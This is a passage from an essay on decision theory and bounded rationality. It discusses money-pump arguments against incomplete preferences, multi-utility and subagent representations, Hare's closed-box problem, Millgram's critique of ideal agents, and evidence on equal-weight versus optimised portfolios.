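If people had settled preferences about the teas, the starting number, the type of question and the order of tasting should all stop affecting their answers, and their final rankings should match the predictions. If the group with high starting numbers still offered more, the first question would have helped to create their values. If the starting number stopped mattering but the order of tasting still mattered, experience would have formed their preferences rather than just uncovered them. The predictions are essential because, even without settled preferences, drinking the teas might give everyone similar new tastes regardless of the order.

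Nobody can try ten careers in random order, but researchers could follow people who have two job offers, ask them to rank the offers several times before deciding, and show a randomly chosen group a list of objectives first. If the list changed many people's rankings and those changes lasted, that would be evidence against settled rankings of jobs. If people who saw no list eventually made the same changes on their own, they probably already had the goals behind those changes.

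## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be led into a sure loss?

Suppose a woman has job offers from a hospital and an orchestra. She doesn't prefer either job, and she doesn't think they are equally good. This gap in her preferences violates the completeness axiom. Some philosophers argue that such gaps are irrational because they let someone lead her through trades that lose her money and gain her nothing.

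### Gaps and indifference

The woman may have a gap in her preferences because she hasn't finished thinking or because she lacks information. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that someone fails to rank two options exactly when her confidence in the relevant beliefs doesn't match the stakes. She may be sure enough that the orchestra will survive to bet a lunch on it, but not her career. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, note that some prevailing models treat gaps as temporary and interpret keeping one's options open as a sign of valuing flexibility.

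Other gaps in an agent's preferences may remain however long the agent thinks. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, gives an example in which a flood threatens your mother, an avalanche threatens your father, and you have time to save only one. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims, so you would receive it if you saved your father. The counselling makes that option slightly better than it would otherwise be, but it doesn't help you choose between your parents.

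The counselling shows that you were not indifferent. If two options are equally good, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. The woman can test herself in the same way by imagining that the hospital adds a $1,000 bonus. If she still can't rank the jobs, there is a gap in her preferences. Watching her toss a coin between the original offers would not reveal this, because someone who was indifferent might do the same. The gap is also limited, since an extra $50,000 might well decide the matter.

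Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, mention a proposal to infer a gap in someone's preferences when they would pay a little to postpone a choice. They also count a preference as missing if it changes with how the question is asked. In one study they describe, 48 per cent of 104 people chose to clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year over cleaning it partially for $250,000. When researchers asked 170 people for the figure that would make two programmes equally good, only 12 per cent gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up. Such changes are weaker evidence of gaps than the small-improvement test provides, because one of the two methods may bias people's answers.

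Bales and colleagues also argue that rationality can't require a finite mind to have complete preferences, because, as Pollock pointed out, such a mind couldn't store a ranking of every outcome. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) answers that a person needs only a method for ranking options when she compares them, as a calculator needs only a method for adding numbers. On his view, she has a gap only if she would compare two options and still not rank them. But a calculator's method always produces an answer, and the woman may have no such method for comparing medicine with music. Someone who hasn't finished comparing the jobs has no gap in Gustafsson's sense, but she too has to choose without a ranking.

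### Losing the bonus

Suppose the woman has accepted the hospital job with the $1,000 bonus. An employment agent offers to swap it for the orchestra job. She has no preference between the two, so she may agree. He then offers to swap the orchestra job for the hospital job without the bonus, and again she may agree. She could have kept the bonus by refusing both swaps. If she tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, she will make both swaps and lose the bonus a quarter of the time.

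Bales and colleagues describe an endless cycle of trades. In the two-job example, the agent swaps the hospital job for the orchestra job, pays ten cents for a slightly better orchestra contract, swaps that for the hospital job and starts again. A thousand rounds cost her $100.

Her preferences allow these trades but don't compel her to make them all. She could stop at the orchestra job, and then the employment agent would gain nothing. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a rule that prevents the loss, under which an agent never chooses an option she likes less than one she earlier turned down. The woman may still swap the hospital job with the bonus for the orchestra job, but she then refuses the hospital job without the bonus, because she likes it less than the one she gave up.

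Thornley proves that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her later choices. Suppose she has two options left, and the rule excludes one because it is worse than something she turned down. The rule would go against her preferences only if the other option were even worse. Both options would then be worse than what she turned down, and she would have foreseen this and not turned it down.

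To follow the rule, she has to remember some of the options she has turned down. After twenty swaps there are twenty of them, but she can forget any that were worse than another on the list. She does have to remember the best hospital job and the best orchestra job, and recognise when a new offer is worse than one of them. If she forgets the bonus, she can lose it again.

Thornley's rule can fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose the orchestra suddenly goes bankrupt, and the hospital offers the woman its job again without the bonus. Under Thornley's rule, she would stay unemployed. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a version that avoids this. She first discards any option that is worse than another she can have now, and considers what she turned down only if several options remain. She therefore takes the hospital job. Petersen proves that agents who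 follow this rule and foresee the possible offers never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when chance affects which offers they get.

If she has not foreseen an offer, the rule can make her act as if she had a new preference. For example, if she has turned down the hospital job with the bonus and the agent unexpectedly offers it without the bonus, she will always keep the orchestra job, although she doesn't rank the two. Petersen shows that the rule can't fill in all her missing preferences this way if options fall into separate groups, with everything comparable inside a group and nothing comparable between groups. But many real gaps in preferences don't fit this pattern. She can compare the orchestra job with the same job plus $50,000, and may be able to compare the better-paid orchestra job with the hospital job, but she can't compare the two jobs without the extra money.

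### A series of offers that forces a loss

Gustafsson thinks a rational person with a gap in her preferences would refuse the first swap, because it can't get her anything she prefers to the hospital job with the bonus and could lead to her losing the bonus. But he constructs a longer series of offers in which this caution costs her money. Suppose she again has the hospital job with a $1,000 bonus, and a difference of a few hundred dollars wouldn't help her rank it against the orchestra job. She knows the agent will make the following offers in order and stop if she accepts one.

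| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | hospital, $900 bonus | she gets the second offer |
| Second | hospital, $800 bonus | she gets the third offer |
| Third | orchestra | she gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | orchestra, after paying a $100 fee | hospital, $1,000 bonus |

She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the third, she may therefore end up paying $100 for a job she could have had for nothing, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to that job. Being cautious, she would accept the third offer. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between the hospital job with $800 and the orchestra job, and she might take either. If she refuses the first offer, she may then get a bonus of $800 instead of $900, with no chance of anything she prefers. So she accepts the first offer and loses $100, although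 she could have kept the whole bonus by refusing every offer.

Thornley's rule prevents this. If she has refused the orchestra job when it was free, she will not pay $100 for it later, so she keeps her full bonus at the last step. This makes it safe for her to refuse the earlier offers.

The two sides disagree about whether an option she can no longer have may affect her choice. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still available to her matter. By the fourth offer, she can no longer take the orchestra job without a fee, and since she doesn't prefer the hospital job to the orchestra job with a fee, he sees nothing irrational in paying. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to follow their plans unless they preferred not to, but he finds no reason for such a requirement. Planning theorists, who expect intentions to be stable, might disagree.

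People who take sunk costs into account usually go wrong by choosing something worse. Thornley's rule does not lead to this mistake, because it applies only to options the woman has not ranked, and she has to choose between them somehow. That is a good reason to adopt the rule, even if breaking it on a particular occasion would not be irrational. Gustafsson also claims that his case for caution holds whatever she expects to do later. This is hard to accept, because she risks nothing by making the first swap if she is certain she will refuse the second.

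Thornley's question is also different from Gustafsson's, which is about what rationality requires. Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, as some AI safety researchers have argued they will. For this purpose, Thornley only needs to show that such systems could avoid losses without complete preferences. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* finds completeness reasonable and asks for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system that lacks it. Completeness matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it.

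### Many utility functions in one agent

A single utility function can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that a utility function can still give a higher number to whatever the agent prefers, but it will also rank options that she doesn't. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok represented the gaps as well by using a set U of utility functions:

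X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every utility function in U

The woman might have two such functions, one that gives more weight to security and one that gives more weight to music.

| | Weight on security | Weight on music |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital with bonus | 9 | 5 |
| Hospital without bonus | 8 | 4 |
| Orchestra | 6 | 7 |

Both functions rank the hospital job higher with the bonus than without it. They disagree about whether the orchestra job is better than either version of the hospital job, so she has no preference between the orchestra job and either version. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) uses a set of expected utilities to give a related result for agents whose probabilities may also be unsettled.

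John Wentworth suggested in "Why Subagents?" (2019) thinking of such an agent as a committee whose members each have their own utility function, and which accepts a trade only if no member objects. It never loses the bonus, because one member always vetoes a swap between the hospital job and the orchestra job. But it can miss a gain. If it starts with the hospital job without the bonus, it refuses the orchestra job, even if it could then have swapped the orchestra job for the hospital job with the bonus.

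Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members would do better by signing a contract that completes the committee's preferences. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose there is a one in four chance that they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and a three in four chance that they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy, and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni. David's average utility is then 2.5, and John's is 1.25.

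They can both do better if John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, decided by a random draw when they sign. They still have a three in four chance of ending up with anchovy, but otherwise they now get pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises to 2.75 and John's to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee has a reason to keep making such contracts until a single utility function can represent its preferences.

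In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument considers only a committee that vetoes trades without looking ahead. An agent with preference gaps could plan the same pattern of swaps without changing its preferences, because both utility functions favour it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their members look ahead when they sign contracts but not when they trade. They also note that members who expect different offers might not agree on the probabilities. Their argument is a good reason to give up the veto but a much weaker one to give up the gaps.

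Wentworth also objected that under Petersen's rule, an agent that has picked a plan acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have set off towards the water. Both points are correct. A single journey fits a complete ranking, but if the mule sometimes goes to the hay and sometimes to the water, its journeys don't show that it prefers either.

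### Two closed boxes

Gaps in preferences also make it hard to choose under uncertainty. In a problem Caspar Hare published in 2010, someone can't rank two prizes, even if a dollar is added to either one. Suppose the prizes are a concert ticket and a theatre ticket. A host tosses a coin to decide which ticket goes in which of two closed boxes, then puts a dollar in the right-hand box while the chooser watches.

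| | Concert ticket on the right | Concert ticket on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | concert ticket and $1 | theatre ticket and $1 |
| Take the left box | theatre ticket | concert ticket |

She would have no preference between the boxes if she could look inside, however the host had filled them, so it seems that she may take either. But the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and she knows of no reason to take the left. Hare also compares the problem with a simpler one, in which a single closed box contains one of the tickets and she can take it with or without a dollar. She clearly ought to take the dollar in that case, and her chances of each prize are the same as in the original problem.

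Hare leans towards prospectism, which permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one consistent way of filling the gaps in an agent's preferences. The right-hand box offers the same chances of each ticket plus a dollar, so it has the higher expected utility however the gaps are filled, and the agent must take it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) discusses a more general principle, which requires people to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes.

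Bales and colleagues disagree. Under their principle of Competitiveness, an action is permissible if, in every possible state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. This permits her to take the left box, because she doesn't rank the two outcomes in either state. With a single box, refusing the dollar is worse in every state, so the principle does not permit it.

One reply to the argument about the dollar uses a case in which a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The charity adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to each box. The recipient can't rank the vouchers by themselves, but she would much rather have a suit and the casual voucher than anything that includes the suit-shop voucher. On heads, the left box holds that combination, so she should take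 the left. Counting each item separately would instead favour the right box, because both boxes give her the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has the dollar.

The example shows that she has to compare whole outcomes, but prospectism already does that. In the ticket case, every utility function in the set gives the right box a higher expected utility, which also supports Hare. And Competitiveness can permit a sure loss if she applies it to one choice at a time. Suppose the host offers the boxes twice, and she knows that he will swap the tickets the second time. If she takes the left box both times, she gets one ticket of each kind, but she could have had the same tickets and $2 by taking the right box both times. She can avoid this loss by applying the principle to both choices together.

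### Required or only convenient

Assuming that people have no gaps in their preferences can also cause problems. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, with no option to say that they can't compare them. Someone who can't compare them may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that she will then appear irrational to an AI system that learns from her choices. They argue that AI systems should allow for incomplete preferences, because a system that is overconfident about what she wants and models her as irrational has less reason to let her overrule it.

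To show that rationality requires completeness, Gustafsson would need a reason for the agent to ignore past options that applies even when considering them would not make her worse off by her own preferences. Alternatively, someone could look for a foreseeable series of trades in which an agent with incomplete preferences loses money even though she remembers what she turned down. Petersen's proofs rule this out under their assumptions, so any such series would have to violate one of those assumptions.

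Simulations could test whether complete preferences help agents with limited memory avoid losses. Researchers could give the agents the same small memory and the same job offers, some of them unexpected. Some agents would fix an arbitrary exchange rate between medicine and music at the start, while others would keep the gaps in their preferences and remember what they had turned down. If the agents with a fixed rate lost less money, people with poor memories would have a practical reason to fill their gaps. The researchers would also need to give the agents new information about the jobs during the simulation, because an agent that fixes its exchange rate too early may turn down a job it would later have wanted. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes ways to measure how incomplete someone's preferences are, which would let researchers test whether people with larger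 gaps lose more.

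## Is there one ideal that all limited agents approximate?

Money pump arguments concern one feature of an ideal agent, complete preferences. Philosophers who use ideal agents as a standard usually add other features, such as consistent beliefs and flawless reasoning. They accept that nobody meets this standard but hold that people are more rational the closer they come to it. Other philosophers doubt that there is a single ideal for all limited agents to approach.

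In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) makes a very general case for this doubt. He complains that recent philosophers of agency mostly try to describe an agent that is "always and one-hundred-percent an agent" and then treat real people as defective versions of it. He thinks they should give up this ideal and study limited agents one type at a time, as botanists once studied plants.

### Staying on course

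If a man kicks a ball across a car park towards his car, a gust of wind or a passing driver may stop it from getting there. If he walks to the car himself, he leans into the wind, goes round anyone in his way and still gets there. Millgram calls this ability to stay on course "determination" and considers it central to agency.

Good reasons can keep an agent from carrying out a decision. A friend of Millgram's has decided, for the sake of her sanity, to keep one day a week for gardening, running and other leisure. But an injured colleague needs her to cover a class, and then her hard drive fails. Each interruption seems to justify giving up the day, but if she gave it up every time, she would never have a day off. To keep to her decision, she has to be able to set most of these reasons aside.

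Millgram says that an agent carries out a "mission", which need not be a goal. A politician who serves his constituents for decades may replace most of his goals, and he never finishes serving them.

Millgram argues that whether an architecture of agency helps people keep pursuing their goals depends on their surroundings. An architecture of agency is the arrangement of states and processes by which an agent decides what to do and carries it through. Money and good health also help in some circumstances and hinder in others. Money removes many obstacles, but managing a fortune can take up all of its owner's time. Good health helps an explorer, but during mass conscription the fit go to the trenches while the sickly carry on with their lives.

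### Where each architecture works

Millgram compares three architectures.

| What drives the agent | Where it works | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | where its goals still make sense | where events make its goals irrelevant |
| Plans | where life is fairly predictable and the agent has resources to spare | in severe poverty or a failed state |
| Feedback | where feeling good is a fair guide to what is going well | where something acts directly on the feeling, as addictive drugs do |

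Millgram gives the example of a desire-driven agent, a social climber who cares only about his standing among the nobility. When a revolution abolishes the nobility, he has no desire left to guide his next action.

Bratman's plan-driven agent habitually sticks to its plans, but this may not guarantee determination. Millgram credits Candace Vogler with noticing that planning suits a society of managers, where other people's plans form a stable background and most people can absorb small setbacks. Suppose a woman has £30 a week left after rent and food, and plans to save £20 of it for a training course. If an unexpected bill of £25 arrives most weeks, her plan fails most weeks. Someone with £300 left over could pay the same bills and keep to the same plan.

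A feedback-driven agent does more of whatever goes well and less of whatever goes badly. It can therefore find new goals when its old ones lapse, as people do in practical induction. But if it tries heroin, the drug produces the signal that things are going well, and the agent may end up caring about nothing else. Millgram says agents driven only by goals or plans are immune to this, because pleasure doesn't change what they pursue.

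Real people have desires, plans and feedback together, and can use one to protect another, as the drinker who stays out of bars does. This makes them more adaptable than any of Millgram's three types, but not equally good at everything, since a plan that protects someone from temptation can also keep him from discovering something worthwhile. In the Tileworld experiments, bold robots did better in slow-changing worlds and cautious ones in fast-changing worlds, which supports Millgram on the narrow question of how often to reconsider. For whole architectures, he relies on plausible examples, which do not measure how much better one architecture does than another.

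### An agent that keeps changing its architecture

A defender of the ideal can reply that a perfect agent would switch architectures whenever its surroundings changed. People already do this to some extent. For example, a researcher who explores questions tentatively may have to learn to work towards targets if she becomes a dean.

Millgram answers with the example of *Zelig*, Woody Allen's film about a man who fits in anywhere. In a hostile society, Zelig would fit in out of fear. On an early kibbutz, really fitting in would mean sharing its members' enthusiasm for an ideal. If he moved from the hostile society to the kibbutz, his old fear couldn't explain why he still fit in.

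The same problem arises for any agent that changes its architecture without limit. An agent stays on course because its architecture gives it a stake in its mission. A desire-driven agent, for example, keeps going because it still wants its goal. If it turns into an agent of another type, it needs a new reason to continue. An ideal agent would also have to be ready for circumstances nobody has imagined, using architectures nobody has described. Millgram concludes that we don't understand what staying on course would be for such an agent, so we can't use it to make sense of real agents.

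This argument shows that we lack a general account of the ideal agent, but not that such an agent is impossible. Millgram accepts that people sometimes keep a mission through a change of this kind. Suppose a woman starts a food bank because she is angry about her brother's poverty, and ten years later runs it because it is part of her weekly plan. Her stake has changed, but she is still feeding hungry people, so her mission seems the same. Identifying a mission by its results is less helpful for the politician, whose idea of what it is to serve his constituents keeps changing. Millgram's argument is therefore stronger for open-ended missions than for those with a clear result.

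A more modest ideal would be the architecture that does best on average across a known range of environments, which is bounded optimality applied to architectures. Suppose a plan-driven agent scores 8 in a stable environment and 2 in a chaotic one, while a feedback-driven agent scores 5 in both. If the environment is stable with probability p, the plan-driven agent does better when

8p + 2(1 − p) > 5, so p > 1/2

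This ideal differs from one range of environments to another, although it doesn't require endless change. It requires a list of the environments in the range and a score that means the same thing in all of them. Millgram's argument gives us reason to doubt that we could have either.

Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, responds to Millgram's earlier scepticism by comparing agency to art. He argues that agency has a nature, but an essentially contested one, so people can argue about what agency is without expecting to settle it. This gives philosophers a common subject but no fixed standard for measuring how far a particular agent falls short.

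### What an unreachable ideal is good for

An ideal can show which changes would be improvements. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a reflective adult checks more of her beliefs for consistency than a young child does, and it seems reasonable to call her more rational for that, although nobody can check them all. Cherniak proposed a much weaker standard, on which a rational person sometimes removes some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs. Someone who removed a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays would meet this standard, but his reasoning seems flawed.

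We can use an unreachable standard to assess a person's belief without blaming her for falling short of it. Such standards may also seem unfair, since it is odd to say that an onlooker ought to lift a ten-ton truck off an injured man if she can't. But Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that judgements about belief can be different. A mother's evidence may justify believing that her son committed a crime even if she is psychologically unable to accept it.

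In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argued that we can measure how far people are from an ideal, and that approaching it in the right way benefits them even if they never reach it. Her main example is the ideal of credences that obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so they would lose 20 cents either way. We can also score their inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't) and adding the squares.

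| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss | Inaccuracy, whatever the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each step towards the ideal reduces both her sure loss and her inaccuracy, so she benefits even if she stops halfway.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that there are only better and better agents and no best one, just as there may be no fastest possible marathon runner. This would be a problem for anyone who derives standards from a description of the perfect agent. It would matter less to someone trying to improve, because a runner can compare two of her times without knowing the fastest possible time.

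### When getting closer makes things worse

"The General Theory of Second Best" (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) showed that when an economy can't meet one condition for the best outcome, it may no longer be desirable to meet the others. The point also applies to people trying to correct their faults.

Suppose a woman's train leaves at 9:00 and the walk to the station takes 30 minutes. She always thinks the walk takes 20 minutes, so she leaves when her watch shows 8:40. But her watch is 10 minutes fast, so she actually leaves at 8:30 and just catches the train. Catching it is worth 10 to her, and waiting 10 minutes on the platform would take away 1.

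| | Watch 10 minutes fast | Watch correct |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the walk takes 20 minutes | catches train: 10 | misses train: 0 |
| Knows the walk takes 30 minutes | catches train after waiting: 9 | catches train: 10 |

If she can't stop underestimating the walk, she shouldn't correct her watch. Fixing only one of the two errors would make her miss the train.

The same thing can happen with credences. If she can't change her credence of 0.6 in rain, lowering her credence in no rain from 0.6 to 0.5 halves her sure loss but raises her inaccuracy from 0.52 to 0.61 if the day turns out dry. The steady improvement in the earlier table depended on her changing both credences together.

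Limited agents can never meet the ideal's condition that thinking takes no time or effort, so imitating an ideal agent in other ways can make them do worse. For example, the repair robot Rosie can do worse by weighing every new option against its plan, although an ideal agent would lose nothing by doing so.

This shows that agents don't reliably do better by resembling an ideal agent in more respects, but it doesn't show that there is no ideal. The woman would do best if her watch and her estimate were both correct, and we need to know that she wants to catch the train before we can say that correcting only the watch makes things worse.

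### Equal shares against optimising

Investment data can be used to test whether copying an ideal method brings people closer to ideal results. In 1952, Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares only about the average and variance of her returns should divide her money. She needs to know each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how the assets' returns move together. In practice, she has to estimate these from past data. A much simpler method, the 1/N rule, is to divide the money equally among the N assets.

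In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the 1/N rule with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. Many of the models were designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors. According to their 2006 draft, *1/N*, each month the researchers estimated each model's inputs from the previous 120 months of data, chose the portfolio the model recommended and recorded that portfolio's return in the following month.

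One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free asset divided by the standard deviation of those returns. The draft gives these monthly figures for Markowitz's original method.

| Data | Best portfolio with hindsight | Markowitz's method using past data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
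| US shares grouped mainly by size and book value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

With perfect information, the optimal portfolio would have done much better than equal shares, but with estimates it did much worse. Some of the more sophisticated models beat equal shares on some of the data, but none did so consistently.

Small errors have large effects because the method tries to exploit every difference between assets. Suppose two assets have the same true average return of 8 per cent, vary equally and have a correlation of 0.99. The investor should split her money evenly. But if she estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the method sets the shares in proportion to

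9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives 635 per cent of her money in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second. Because of an error of one percentage point, she would have to borrow over five times her wealth in the second asset and sell it to buy more of the first.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data Markowitz's method would need in order to win. In the simplest case, the investor already knows how the assets vary and has to estimate only their expected returns. The method then beats equal shares on average if

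M > N / (S² − E²)

where M is the number of months of data, S is the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio and E is that of equal shares. The draft uses 0.15 and 0.12 to represent the US stock market. With 25 assets, the investor needs 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months, which is 257 years. With 50 assets, she needs twice as long. If the ratios were 0.40 and 0.20, about 17 years would be enough for 25 assets. The published study puts the requirement for the US market at around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, and says that this applies to the improved models too.

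Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who defends simple rules of thumb, made the result famous. As Collins recounts in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Gigerenzer writes that investors with fifty funds would have to wait about 500 years for the complex method to beat equal shares. Collins warns that the research behind this claim is messier. The 2006 draft says that it uses equal shares as a benchmark and does not recommend them as a strategy.

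### Better estimates or simpler rules

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) argue in *In Defense of Optimization* that the problem is the estimates, not the optimising, because short runs of past returns often produce implausible expectations. When they used longer runs, or made up plausible expected returns, optimised portfolios usually beat portfolios split equally among the assets.

Using more data does not seem to be enough. DeMiguel and colleagues got similar results in their draft when they kept all the earlier months. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023 and also found that no model consistently beat equal shares, even with longer estimation periods. More models now beat equal shares on particular datasets. Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal shares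 on US stocks grouped by size and book value, but only 0.06 against 0.22 on US industries.

The suggestion to start from plausible expectations is more promising, since it adds information that past returns don't contain. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) similarly found that investors with even a modest ability to forecast returns benefit substantially from optimising. That finding doesn't help an investor who can't tell whether she has that ability.

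Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that the 1/N rule of equal shares approaches the optimum as the number of assets grows, if a single factor drives all their returns and their separate risks average out. When there are few assets compared with the amount of data, they find that combining equal shares with an optimised portfolio does better than equal shares alone.

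Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love reached a similar conclusion about rules of thumb in "Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors" (2018). Tallying, for example, predicts which of two cities is larger by counting the clues in favour of each, such as having an airport or a university, without giving more reliable clues more weight. They proved that tallying gives the same answers as Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior assumptions. Weaker assumptions produce models between tallying and ordinary statistical regression, which relies entirely on the data. These intermediate models did best in all their simulations.

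A simple case shows why. Suppose the true returns of some funds differ from the average by an amount whose square is typically 1, and an investor's estimates of these differences have a typical squared error of 4. If she ignores her estimates, her average squared error is 1. If she trusts them fully, it is 4. If she takes one fifth of each estimated difference, it is

(1/5)² × 4 + (4/5)² × 1 = 0.8

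which is better than either. On this view, simple rules do well because their built-in assumptions roughly fit the environment, and ignoring information is never ideal.

But Parpart and colleagues set aside the effort that computation takes. To know that one fifth is the right fraction, the investor has to work out the 1 and the 4, and that may take more effort than the improvement from 1 to 0.8 is worth.

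### What counts as success

These studies can show which method suits which conditions because the researchers agree on what a good portfolio is. They measure how badly a method does by comparing it with the best portfolio in hindsight. Equal shares therefore win by a standard from the theory of optimal choice, although the investor who uses them never optimises. This counts against copying an ideal investor's method, but the ideal can still be used to measure results.

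Even in investment, the ranking of methods can change with the measure, and we can't tell from the data which measure an investor ought to use. One cautious method minimises variance and forbids selling borrowed assets. The 2006 draft ranks it fourth by Sharpe ratio but ninth by certainty-equivalent return, which is the risk-free return that an investor would accept instead.

David Thorstad's *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024) shows how a theory could have a common standard without an ideal agent. Following Simon, Thorstad asks how limited people should go about their inquiries, instead of starting from the beliefs an ideal reasoner would have. On his view, roughly, whether a way of inquiring is rational depends on its consequences, given the person's abilities and circumstances. A doctor with two minutes to spare may be right to use a short checklist, and a colleague with a free afternoon may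 be right to order tests. Neither has to imitate a perfect doctor, but to say that each has chosen well, we need some way of ranking the consequences.

Millgram seems to need a common standard too, because he compares architectures by how well they keep an agent on its mission. Determination is not enough as a standard, since someone addicted to heroin may show a great deal of it in getting the drug through illness, poverty and arrest. Nor is it enough for Millgram to say that she has failed because the drug took her away from her earlier missions. A lawyer who gives up her practice to become a nurse also leaves an earlier mission, and she may change her life for the better. To explain why the addict is worse off and the nurse may not be, Millgram would have to say something about which missions are worth having.
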